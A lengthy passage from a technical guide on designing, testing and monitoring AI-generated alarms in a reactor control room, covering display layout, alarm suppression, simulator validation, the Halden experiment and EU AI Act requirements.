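The reactor can use all three designs. A red alarm should recommend a specific action, because the operator has to act without checking. A yellow alarm should open a short procedure whose first step is to look at the heat trend. When the flag for unfamiliar conditions is on, the display should show the plant's state and the rule for flagged alarms instead of a recommended value.

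The red alarm could read: "Cut the feed by 30% and hold. About 3 in 4 of these alarms are real." The countdown to the latest safe moment to act would appear beside it. Engineers should choose the size of the cut in advance, using simulations and the judgement of experienced operators, and record it during rationalization. A fixed value is easier to follow and check than one a model keeps changing.

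The software should also apply these rules, whose values are again invented:

| Rule | At the reactor |
|---|---|
| Show the action only if | The training data covers the current product and feed rate, all readings are current, the feed valve responds, and more than 3 minutes remain |
| Check the effect | 4 minutes after the cut, the reaction should produce no more heat than the water removes |
| Repeat once if | The heat is still out of balance and the latest safe moment has not passed |
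| Stop following the advice if | A condition in the first row no longer holds, the second cut fails, or a colleague finds a cause that needs a different response |
| Restore the feed when | Someone has repaired the fault or shown that the cooling is sound |

The 4 minutes include 3 for the cut to take effect and 1 to look at the trend. If the forecast is 9 to 16 minutes, an operator who cuts the feed by minute 2 can judge the result by minute 6. A second cut then takes effect by minute 9, the earliest time in the forecast. An operator who makes the first cut later may not have time for a second, so in that case the display should show an instruction to prepare for shutdown if the first cut fails.

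When a condition fails, the software should remove the recommended value and give the reason, for example "Water flow signal lost. Feed advice withdrawn." If the operator has already cut the feed, the message should add "Keep the feed where it is until you have checked the heat trend." Otherwise, the operator might take the withdrawal as an instruction to restore the feed.

The operator must also be able to choose a different action without first entering a reason. The software can prompt for one once the reactor is stable.

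## Arranging the information on the screen

The reactor's AI alarm could come with a recommended action, a countdown, a probability, three readings, a history panel and a record of the model. An operator with only a few minutes cannot read all of it. The time available largely determines what should appear with the alarm, what the operator can open, and what stays in the engineers' records. Guidelines and simulator experiments help designers position information, choose colours and handle alarm floods, but the experiments described here used alarms generated by fixed limits and written rules, so they are only indirect evidence about AI alarms.

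### A budget in seconds

In an invented example, an alarm sounds 5 minutes before shutdown and a load reduction needs 3 minutes to take effect, so the operator has 2 minutes to start it.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and turn to the screen | 30 |
| Read the message | 15 |
| Look at the heat trend | 60 |
| Decide and cut the feed | 15 |

These steps take up all the available time. If the operator needed another 15 seconds to call up the trend, they would cut the feed too late, so the trend has to appear with the alarm. A message twice as long would cause the same delay.

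When the forecast is 9 to 16 minutes, the operator should cut the feed by minute 6. The same steps then leave 4 minutes, which is enough to open a procedure or the history panel, so both can be one action away.

### Three levels of detail

ISA-101, the ISA standard for operator screens, arranges displays in levels, from an overview of the operator's whole area down to diagnostic detail. The information for a single alarm can be arranged the same way.

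| Level | Items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With the alarm | Response, latest moment to act, how often such alarms are real, main abnormal reading, heat trend, any silencing in force | The operator needs these to act or check in time |
| One action away | Short procedure, causes of earlier alarms, closest past case, state of the pump and valves | These help to tell causes apart, which is useful only when several minutes remain |
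| Engineering record | Sensor codes, model version, saved inputs, each sensor's contribution, alarm thresholds | These do not change the operator's response |

Some items move up the screen when there is a problem, such as a missing water flow signal. When the model is new, a notice saying so replaces the stated frequency until engineers have checked the model's positive predictive value (PPV).

### The finished display

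The alarm always appears in the same area of the reactor's main screen. When there is no alarm, that area shows the model's status, so operators know where to look, and they see the heat trend often enough to recognise a normal one.

| Part of the area | No alarm | Yellow alarm | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top line | "Cooling monitor running, last calculation 14:02" | "CHECK the heat trend. About 1 in 50 of these alarms are real" | "CUT THE FEED by 30% and hold. About 3 in 4 of these alarms are real" |
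| Clock | Blank | Countdown to the latest safe moment to cut the feed, with the forecast range in small type | Same |
| Evidence | "Covers loss of cooling only. Product and feed rate in training data" | Water flow, temperature rise and motor current with normal ranges, and "Possible sensor fault" if they disagree | "Water flow 30% low" |
| Graph | Heat produced and heat removed | Same | Same |
| Beside the graph | Reactor temperature and the 85°C alarm | Same | Same |

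One click on a yellow alarm opens the procedure and the history panel. After a red alarm, both stay closed until the operator cuts the feed. The evidence line then changes to "Feed cut at 14:05. Check heat balance at 14:09."

If the product is not in the training data, the display removes the frequency, the countdown, the forecast range and the recommended value. The top line becomes "Product not in training data. Check the heat trend. Cut the feed if it is unclear." The reactor temperature stays beside the 95°C shutdown limit, so the operator can still judge roughly how much time is left.

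### When 5 minutes or less remain

As time runs out, the display removes some items but keeps the rest in place, so that an operator in a hurry does not have to search for them.

| Time left in the forecast | Instruction for a yellow alarm | Instruction for a red alarm | Removed from the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 minutes | Check the heat trend, and cut the feed if it confirms the failure | Cut the feed by 30% and hold | Nothing |
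| 4.5 to 5 minutes | Same | Same | Procedure, history, frequency and forecast range |
| 3 to 4.5 minutes | Cut the feed if the 85°C alarm is on. If it is off, check the heat trend | Same | The three readings as well |
| Less than 3 minutes | Prepare for shutdown if the 85°C alarm is on. If it is off, check the heat trend | Too late to cut the feed, prepare for shutdown | Same |

The instruction changes at 4.5 minutes because reading the message, looking at the trend and deciding take 90 seconds, and the load reduction takes another 3 minutes.

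Below that limit, the conventional alarm provides a faster check. At 2°C a minute, a reactor 4.5 minutes from shutdown has already reached 86°C, so the 85°C alarm should be on. If it is off, the AI alarm may be false, the reactor may have more time than forecast, or the thermometer may have failed. The heat trend relies mainly on other instruments, so it is still worth checking. This rule works only if the temperature can't rise much faster than 2°C a minute. If simulations show that it can, the engineers need a limit below 85°C.

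### The Halden experiment

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes a test of alarm displays with working operators. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran the test on a full control-room simulator.

Twelve operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland took part, working in pairs on a simulated plant that closely resembled their own. They averaged about ten years' control-room experience. After at least two days of practice on the simulator, each pair handled 16 faults, half simple and half complex. The complex faults included a small loss of coolant and the loss of the main transformer in heavy snow.

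The crews used eight combinations of these features:

- *Display.* The tile version gave each of about 1,400 alarms a fixed place across eight screens. The mixed version kept tiles for the important alarms and added a message list. The integrated version combined the list with alarms inside the plant diagrams.
- *Reduction.* The system showed every alarm, or removed nuisance alarms, or removed both nuisance and redundant alarms. Nuisance alarms were status messages, momentary alarms and alarms irrelevant to the plant's current state. Removing them cut the number of alarms by about half, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about three-quarters.
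- *Availability.* The removed alarms either appeared silently in a low-priority list on separate screens, or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.

An expert scored each crew on how many of the expected steps it carried out, with the steps weighted by importance. The researchers also compared the plant's final state with the best achievable one, asked the operators to rate their workload, and paused each run three times to test their situation awareness.

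| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All tiles or mixed display | Task score 88 against 75 for simple faults, but 70 against 73 for complex ones (p = 0.06) |
| Nuisance or full reduction, on the mixed display | Task score 68 against 76 (p < 0.05), but no reduction scored about the same as full reduction |
| Low-priority list or suppression | No significant difference in task score |
| The same, for workload | 39 against 37 with nuisance reduction, 37 against 41 with full reduction (p < 0.06) |
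| The same, for situation awareness | Better with suppression early in a fault, worse late (p < 0.01) |
| Any feature, for the state of the plant | No significant difference |

Every crew detected and handled every fault. The few differences are hard to interpret because the researchers ran many tests and counted any result below p = 0.1 as significant, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. They were puzzled that crews did no worse with all the alarms than with a quarter of them.

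The 12 operators' preferences were much clearer. Ten ranked full reduction first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Eight made the mixed display their first choice, and 10 preferred suppression to the low-priority list. These preferences are good evidence of what was convenient to use, but the task scores do not show that the preferred designs made operators more effective.

The researchers concluded that alarm design really had made little difference because all the designs were good, the simulator offered many other sources of information, and the operators changed their approach when one source became hard to use. Several stopped reading the message list when it filled up and used the tiles instead. This explanation is plausible, but six crews are too few to rule out moderate effects. The experiment also included no poor designs, so it does not show that a plant can safely ignore the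 guidelines.

### The rules and what supports them

Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission review nuclear control rooms using a handbook called NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, now in its fourth revision (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). For guidance that went into the previous edition, the Commission drew on existing standards, experiments, plant experience and records of digital failures, then had the result peer reviewed. Many design rules have a similarly mixed basis.

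| Rule | Reason | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Give key alarms fixed positions | Operators recognise an alarm by its place without reading it | Experiments with mixed results, and operators' comments |
| Show all high-priority alarms without scrolling | Busy operators stop scrolling | Operators' comments at Halden |
| Use full words | Abbreviations take time to decode | An experiment with 12 pilots |
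| Blink a symbol beside the message | A blinking message can be dark when the operator glances at it | Operators' comments at Halden |
| Show trends and directions | A single value does not show whether things are getting worse | Operators' comments and expert agreement |
| Keep bright colours for abnormal conditions | Bright colours on healthy equipment compete with alarms | Expert agreement |
| Set priority by consequence and time | The operator should deal first with what is serious and soon | Expert agreement |
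| Give important alarms their own sound | Operators can hear that they matter | Accident investigation |

Giving alarms fixed positions has some of the strongest support. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites a 1984 experiment by Kragt in which 24 chemical-plant trainees did worse with a message list than with fixed positions, especially when there were many alarms. But the Halden crews did better with a tile for every alarm only when the faults were simple, and they found new alarms hard to spot when hundreds of tiles were in use. The reactor display therefore gives fixed positions to only a few alarms.

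Silencing the reactor alarm should leave its message and countdown on the screen. This rule comes partly from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes. The important ones sounded like the rest, and a single button stopped every sound and every flashing light.

The priority of an AI alarm should reflect the probability that the alarm is real, as well as the severity of the event and the time left to respond. Suppose a conventional alarm warns of a certain loss of £50,000 while a yellow AI alarm warns of a possible £1,000,000 shutdown. Only 1.8% of yellow alarms are real, so the expected loss from the shutdown is £18,000, and the operator should deal with the conventional alarm first if both leave the same time to respond. A red alarm represents an expected loss of £750,000 and comes before either. This calculation suits production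 losses, but severity should decide the priority where people could be hurt.

Colour schemes can also conflict. In the Halden system, red and yellow marked first and second priority, but on the reactor's AI alarm they mean "act" and "check". A plant that uses both schemes should also state the colour's meaning in the message, so that nobody takes a yellow conventional alarm as a signal to check and wait.

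The AI alarm should be labeled as a prediction and appear in the same chronological list as the conventional alarms. The Halden operators wanted one sequence because the order of alarms helped them work out how a fault had begun. Showing AI alarms in a separate window supplied by the AI vendor would split that sequence.

Names must also match across the alarm, the graph and the procedure. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 official event reports from Chinese nuclear plants. Interface problems contributed to 42.6% of the events, and the odds that someone had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the others. The reports cover only what went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often the same screens worked well. Still, using one name for the cooling water flow in all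 three places takes little effort.

The rules give less guidance on AI. The definition of an alarm in ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 covers AI alarms but sets no minimum PPV. The NUREG-0700 guidelines tested at Halden date from 1996 and concern processing rules that engineers write. But one of them applies directly: processing should not be so complex that operators struggle to judge whether the resulting alarm is valid. A model that hides alarms without giving a reason would violate that guideline.

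### Grouping, hiding or listing redundant alarms

Suppose a reactor shutdown sets off 40 alarms, 30 of which only report its consequences. The designer can treat those 30 in several ways.

| Method | On the screen | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 10 alarms and one line, "Reactor shutdown, 30 alarms" | Shows the common cause | An alarm with a different cause goes unnoticed inside the group |
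| Suppression | 10 alarms and "30 hidden" | Least to read | The operator has to suspect that something is missing |
| Low-priority list | 10 alarms, with 30 on another screen without sound | Everything is visible | The second list distracts, or the operator reads the wrong one |

Earlier experiments reviewed by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission do not consistently favour one method. In 1985, Baker and colleagues found that removing about half the alarms had little effect on the performance of seven two-person crews. Fujita tested colour-coded priorities on nine three-person crews. They found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios, but were no quicker to find the first. In 1992, Fink and colleagues reported that operators missed half as many unusual alarms when a screen hid the ones that normally follow a shutdown. However, they compared that screen with ordinary tiles, so the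 type of display may explain part of the improvement.

Operators in the Halden experiment found little of use in the low-priority list, but they did not want alarms removed completely. After a shutdown, they used routine alarms to confirm that each expected step had happened. This fits the earlier conclusion by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues that reducing alarms can deprive operators of information. The experiment did not test grouping alarms under a common cause.

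At the reactor, it seems best to group alarms that are consequences of a known event, and to suppress status messages and alarms that don't apply in the current plant state. In both cases, the operator should be able to see the hidden alarms with one action. The group should also flag any expected alarm that is missing, such as "Feed valve closed: not received", because an operator who sees only "30 alarms" will not notice that there should have been 31. Once the plant is stable, the full list can open automatically, since the Halden operators' awareness late in a fault was worse with suppression.

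### When an AI decides what to hide

An engineer can read and test a written rule such as "hide the high-level alarm while the very-high-level alarm is active". A learned model may hide an alarm because that alarm rarely mattered in past alarm floods. If low water flow has always followed a pump failure, the model may hide a low-flow alarm even when the cause this time is a blocked strainer.

Small error rates add up. Suppose 5 of the 40 alarms need a response of their own, and the model wrongly hides 2% of such alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one is:

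1 − 0.98^5 = about 10%

To hide an important alarm in no more than 1% of alarm floods, with about five important alarms per flood, the model could wrongly hide only about 0.2% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 important alarms, or 300 floods, with no errors. Few plants could collect that many. Errors are also likely to cluster, since an unfamiliar upset can cause the model to misclassify several alarms at once.

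An alarm based on a prediction can also hide evidence that the prediction is wrong. Under a cause-and-effect rule, the 85°C alarm counts as redundant because failing cooling causes it. If the reactor's AI alarm could suppress the 85°C alarm, a measurement would be hidden on the basis of an uncertain forecast, and the operator would lose the quick check for the last 4.5 minutes.

Hiding alarms also distorts later training. Operators don't respond to alarms they can't see, so a model trained on their responses will become more likely to keep hiding the same alarms.

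It is safer to let the AI sort and group alarms, but to let only reviewed written rules hide them. Neither the AI nor the rules should hide an alarm that the plant counts as a safety measure, or one that could confirm or contradict an AI alarm. When any other alarm is hidden, the operator should be able to retrieve the original message, its arrival time and the reason it was hidden. The display should show the number of hidden alarms and whether hiding is on. The Halden operators objected to letting people change the level of alarm reduction during operation, because a colleague might not realise which level was in use.

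If the grouping software fails during a flood, the grouped alarms should return to the chronological list without sounding again. If they sounded again, the operator would face a second flood made up of old alarms.

### The water-industry trial

Northumbrian Water, which supplies 2.7 million customers in England, is leading the Smart Alarm Management (SAM) project. The company says the software will rank alerts, identify their root cause and recommend what to do. The project's partners are the software company Softwire, Anglian Water, Wessex Water and EEMUA. The water regulator Ofwat's innovation fund awarded the project £1,661,838, according to Smart Water Magazine.

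Softwire's *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning* reports that each operator receives about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200. Machine learning groups alarms by root cause, so 20 alarms might become one item. Generative AI then gathers related information and recommends an action. In a proof of concept on Northumbrian Water's data, grouping reduced the number of alarms by 75%.

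If that reduction applied evenly, each operator would have about 11 items an hour on average and 50 at the peak. The average would be just under the ISA-18.2 maximum, but the peak would be about four times that maximum. An item that combines 20 alarms may also take longer to assess than a single alarm. Before trusting a group, an operator would need to know how often the software grouped unrelated alarms together, and the published figures do not include this.

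Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reported in November 2026 that SAM's technical team had completed the architecture and a plan for developing the AI. A second team is preparing alarm-management guidelines for the water industry, drawing on standards from oil and gas. The partners have not yet built the full tool, so there are no results on whether operators find urgent faults sooner or miss faults hidden by the software's grouping.

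## Testing the display and monitoring it in service

The reactor display relies on operators to check yellow alarms even though 49 in 50 are false, to cut the feed promptly on a red alarm, and to notice a cooling failure when the model raises no alarm. The plant can test whether operators do so by using a simulator before installing the display and its own records afterwards. The simulator test has to include cases in which the display misleads the operators, because a test with only correct alarms and advice cannot show that the display is unsafe.

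### Cases that could make the display fail

The team should decide before the test which results would count as failure. At the reactor, the display could fail the test if crews miss more real cooling failures with it than with the 85°C alarm alone, or if they follow wrong messages in more than an agreed share of runs. Comparing the display with the 85°C alarm requires some runs without the AI alarm.

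| Case | What happens | Right response | Sign of an unsafe display |
|---|---|---|---|
| True red alarm | The pump fails and every message is correct | Cut the feed at once | The crew checks first and cuts too late |
| True yellow alarm | A valve slowly drifts shut | Check the heat trend, then cut the feed | The crew acknowledges the alarm and does nothing |
| False yellow alarm | The flow sensor drifts low | Compare the other readings and leave the feed alone | The crew cuts the feed because the heat trend repeats the sensor's error |
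| Missed event | Cooling fails while the status line reads "Cooling monitor running" | Act on the trend or the 85°C alarm | The crew responds later than without the AI alarm |
| Wrong explanation | Cooling fails, but the message reads "Possible sensor fault" | Cut the feed | The crew dismisses the alarm |
| Wrong advice | The recommended 30% cut is too small | Check the heat balance and cut again | The crew holds the feed at 30% while the reactor heats up |

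The last three cases are easy to leave out because they require the team to make its own product fail. Without them, the test cannot measure overtrust, as the formaldehyde-plant experiment showed.

Each crew should face a different version of a case on each display, such as a failed pump on one and a blocked strainer on the other, so that nobody recognises the fault from the first trial. The order of the displays should also vary between crews, or practice will make the later display look better.

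### Base rates and workload in the simulator

The reactor has a yellow alarm about every eight days, and about one in 50 is real. No simulator test can run at that pace, so teams usually make real failures much more common in the test. This distorts both the totals and the operators' behaviour.

Applying the test's error rates to the number of alarms the plant has each year corrects the totals. Suppose crews handle 20 real and 20 false yellow alarms, miss 2 of the real ones, and cut the feed needlessly on 4 of the false ones. In the test, the misses would cost £2 million and the needless cuts £80,000. The plant has 0.8 real yellow alarms a year and 42.8 false ones. At the same error rates, misses would cost about £80,000 a year and needless cuts about £171,000, so the plant would gain more by reducing the needless cuts.

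Weighting the results does not correct for the effect of the alarm mix on a crew's behaviour. A crew that has found half of its alarms to be real will take the next one more seriously than a crew that has just dismissed 40 in a row. At least some crews should therefore work through a realistic mix. At one alarm every 15 minutes, 49 false alarms and 1 real one take 12.5 hours, spread over two days, with the real alarm near the end. If the plant can't run a test this long, it should report the mix it used and treat the response to yellow alarms as a best case.

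The team should run each case in a quiet period and again during an alarm flood from a separate upset. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments with students, adding just one task led people who had checked doubtful alarms to ignore them.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Correct actions | Whether the crew cut the feed when it should have, and left it alone when it should have |
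| Time | Minutes from the start of the fault to the first check and to the feed cut |
| Checks made | Which readings the crew compared before acting |
| Compliance | Share of alarms on which the crew did what the message asked, counted separately for true and false alarms |
| Reliance | How often the crew looked at the heat trend during silence, and how late it found a missed event |
| Situation awareness | Answers to questions about the plant's state while the simulator is paused, the same questions for both displays |
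| Workload | A rating after each run, and performance on other tasks |

The heat trend is always on the reactor's screen, so a log of opened displays cannot show whether anyone looked at it. Eye trackers can record this in a simulator, but Amazu and colleagues consider them too intrusive for daily work. Engineers can instead replace the acknowledge button on yellow alarms with two buttons, "Heat balance normal" and "Heat balance failing", and compare the answer with the recorded trend. An answer that comes within two seconds, or contradicts the trend, suggests that the operator did not check the trend.

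In the formaldehyde plant's first scenario, Amazu and colleagues used the simulator's logs to measure three durations from the start of the fault. Reaction time ran until the participant switched the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual, response time until the last adjustment, and recovery time until the alarm cleared. Measuring from the start of the fault is useful because it includes the time people take to notice the problem.

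However, their grade for overall performance would not suit a safety test. It rated the fastest quarter of participants "optimal" and the slower half "poor", so a quarter would earn the top grade even if everyone acted too late. Their scale of consequences, which ran from safe operation through shutdown to implosion of the tank, is a better model because it allows for every participant failing.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction cannot replace these measures. Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 8 out of 10, but one acts on red alarms and checks yellow ones, while the other cuts the feed on every alarm. Only the first operator is using the display well. Operators can also like a display that does not affect their performance, as the Halden experiment showed. Interviews are still valuable for finding out why someone made a mistake or which message was confusing.

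### How little a small test can show

Suppose crews go through 30 real cooling failures and handle all of them correctly. By the same rule as for false alarm rates, the highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

That gives a limit of 9.5%, so operators could still fail nearly one time in ten. With one failure in the 30 trials, the limit rises to about 15%.

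| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials needed without any failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The trials must also be independent. If five crews each handle six cases, a crew that has misunderstood a message may get all six wrong. In the worst case, the 30 trials provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

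A small test can expose a bad display but may miss rare failures. If crews fail one time in five, 30 independent trials will almost certainly include at least one failure. If they fail one time in 50, the chance of seeing a failure is only about 45%. The team should therefore find the cause of every failure, even if average performance looks good.

Comparing two displays takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one display raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, the team needs about 200 independent trials with each. Finding no significant difference with a handful of crews is therefore no evidence that a new display is as safe as the old one.

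### Who takes part, and for how long

Students can help early in the design by testing whether people can read a message in 15 seconds or find the heat trend. The final test needs the operators who will use the display. They know the plant, work with colleagues, and are accountable for lost production, so they may catch errors that students miss, or hesitate where students would act. Operators who helped design the display should not take part in the final test, because they already know what each message is supposed to mean.

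Even a test with working operators usually lasts a few days, but behaviour can change over months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the algorithm's advice changed with repeated use or lasted after the advice stopped. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions. More than half of the trials concerned medicine.

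In this rapid review, an AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and one author checked the extracted data, correcting 36 of the entries on repeated exposure. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the gap is large. At the reactor, each of five crews gets about ten alarms a year, so a crew would take nearly three years to make 28 decisions. An experiment that fits those decisions into an afternoon leaves out the long quiet periods in which operators forget how to check.

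Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a single average hides. The invented figures below show how this works for the reactor.

| Earlier use of the display | Display available today | Failures handled in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 60% |
| None | Yes | 85% |
| Six months | Yes | 70% |
| Six months | No | 45% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 25 percentage points, and is all that a one-day test would measure. The *habituation effect* is the change that comes from repeated use, here a loss of 15 points, so the total effect after six months is a gain of 10 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have lost the display with people who never had it, and here it is also a loss of 15 points.

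To measure all these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the aid throughout, giving others none, and starting or withdrawing it at staggered times for the rest. The design needs at least two people or crews for every period, so five crews could cover only two periods. It also assumes that participants don't influence each other, which is unrealistic for crews that hand over to one another every shift.

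Showing the display for a random half of the alarms would be easier, but if operators gradually learn to ignore it, the trial will exaggerate its long-term benefit because they will have had only half the usual exposure. A single plant could instead repeat a few simulator cases during refresher training, for example after one, six and twelve months, including one with the display off. This would not separate the display's effect from other changes at the plant, but it could reveal a large decline.

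### Validation in stages

O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012), in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, set out the procedure known as NUREG-0711. Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission use it to review how applicants for nuclear licences and licence amendments have designed for human operators. The simulator test comes late in the process, after cheaper checks have removed the simpler faults:

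1. The team chooses a range of operating conditions to test, including failures and difficult tasks.
2. It compares the display with the task analysis to confirm that operators have the information and controls they need, and to find items they don't need.
3. It compares the display with design guidelines, such as those in the NUREG-0700 handbook by O'Hara and colleagues.
4. Crews work through scenarios on a realistic simulator. This stage is *integrated system validation*, which tests the equipment, software and people together.
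5. The team resolves the problems it found and retests where necessary.
6. After installation, the plant confirms that the finished display matches the tested one, and keeps monitoring how people perform with it.

O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, provide the method and review criteria for the fourth stage.

At the reactor, the second stage might show that the screen lacks the pump's motor current, and the third might show that the alarm and the procedure use different names for the water flow. Discovering either problem with five crews in a simulator would be wasteful. Passing the first three stages does not show that operators will respond correctly, because a busy crew can still draw the wrong conclusion from a display that contains all the right information.

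NUREG-0711 predates current AI alarms and sets no minimum positive predictive value (PPV). Its stages still apply because they test whether people can do their work with the display, whatever software produces the alarm. For an AI alarm, the plant should expand the conditions in the first stage to include events the model misses and explanations it gets wrong.

### What to monitor in service

Continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour is one of the eight functions in the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues. The plant also needs to monitor how operators respond, since an accurate alarm doesn't help if operators ignore it.

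| Indicator | How to read it at the reactor |
|---|---|
| PPV, with its 95% interval | Separately for red and yellow alarms, with prevented or unknown cases counted apart |
| False alarms a month | About 4 expected, review at 9 |
| Unacknowledged alarms | Separately for quiet and busy hours |
| Overridden or silenced alarms | With the reason, and whether the operator proved right |
| Time to respond | From the alarm to the answer on a yellow alarm, or to the feed cut on a red one |
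| Missed events | Every cooling failure that reached 85°C, or came to light in maintenance, without an AI alarm |

A plant that monitors only the PPV will be slow to detect a decline in the model's performance. If 3 of the year's 4 red alarms were real, the 95% interval for the PPV runs from about 28% to 95%, using the uniform prior from the section on alarm histories. That interval is too wide to rule out a large decline.

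The count of false alarms gives an earlier warning. The expected number at the reactor is 43.8 a year, or 3.65 a month. If separate false alarms arise independently, a month with nine or more should occur by chance about once in six or seven years. If the false alarm rate doubles, each month has about a 31% chance of reaching nine, so staff would typically notice the change within three or four months. As on the history panel, repeats from one faulty sensor count as one event.

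Misses are rarer, so each one deserves an investigation. A model working as expected misses about one failure every five years, and the chance of two or more misses in a single year is less than 2%. Two misses in a year are therefore good evidence that the hit rate has fallen or that the model has not been working for some of that time.

### Signs of alarm fatigue and overtrust

| What the records show | Likely problem | What to change |
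|---|---|---|
| Operators answer yellow alarms within two seconds, or their answers contradict the trend | Alarm fatigue from false alarms | Repair the sensor behind most of them, or set a stricter threshold |
| Responses are slow only when many alarms arrive together | Alarm fatigue from overload | Cut other alarms, or add staff in upsets |
| Operators silence alarms more often and respond late even to red ones | Distrust spreading from yellow to red | Make the two levels easier to tell apart, and show crews the red alarms' record |
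| Operators cut the feed on false yellow alarms although the trend is normal | Overtrust in alarms | Show the contradicting reading more prominently, and practise with false alarms |
| In simulator drills, crews find silent failures later than they used to | Overtrust in silence | Practise with misses, and add an earlier fixed-limit alarm |

Operators who never override a red alarm are using the display as designed, not overtrusting it. Even when one alarm in four is false, this is justified because ignoring a real alarm would do more harm than responding to a false one. A high override rate can also be appropriate if the operators are usually right. Engineers should therefore compare responses to true and false alarms instead of setting a target for overrides.

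Real yellow alarms occur only 0.8 times a year, too rarely for plant records to show how well operators respond to them. The records also contain too few misses to measure reliance, so both have to be measured in simulator drills. When performance declines over time, Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews, because a shrinking benefit can mean that people are following the advice too readily or that they have begun to ignore it.

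### After a model update

A new model version can be more accurate overall and still miss a failure that the old one caught. Before installing it, engineers should run both versions on the same recorded data from failures and normal operation, and examine every case where their outputs differ.

The new version should then run alongside the old one, with engineers recording its alarms but not showing them to operators. A month of this can reveal a large rise in false alarms, but it provides little evidence about the hit rate, because there is a 72% chance that no cooling failure occurs in any given month. Evidence about the hit rate has to come from the stored and simulated failures.

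If the update changes a message, the meaning of a colour or the time available, crews should repeat the affected simulator cases. The plant should also start a new record for the PPV.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, has specific rules for high-risk AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own model can be both provider and deployer.

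| Article | Who must act | Main requirements | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that cover accuracy, known limitations and how to interpret the output | Hit rate, PPV and the products in the training data |
| 14 | Provider, through the design | People can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system | Model status, flag for unfamiliar conditions and freedom to choose another action |
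| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Operator training and the indicators above |

Article 13 does not specify the PPV as the measure of accuracy, so a vendor might supply only a hit rate. The buyer should therefore ask for the PPV at the plant's own base rate. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which also leaves room for judgement.

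*Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. A warning in a manual might partly meet that requirement, but it is unlikely to prevent complacency, since even experience and practice do not reliably do so. Results from simulator tests that include missed events and wrong explanations would be much better evidence that people can oversee the system.

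Control-room systems can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This could include an alarm in a grid control room or a waterworks. Annex III does not name refineries or chemical plants, but an AI system there can qualify under Annex I if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent safety assessment. For civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

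*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The definition excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation. The reactor's AI alarm would probably fall outside the definition, because it protects production while an independent shutdown protects people and equipment. If the plant removed that shutdown and relied on the alarm instead, the alarm could qualify.

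The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, but it postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. For Annex I systems, the Commission can limit requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 where product law already gives equal protection. Machinery will follow its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

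A system on the market before the relevant date can stay in use, and the provider can keep selling the same model, as long as its design does not change significantly. The amendment's explanation of this rule doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A plant that expects regular model updates should agree with its vendor in advance on who will assess each update and who will supply the missing documents if the full rules begin to apply.
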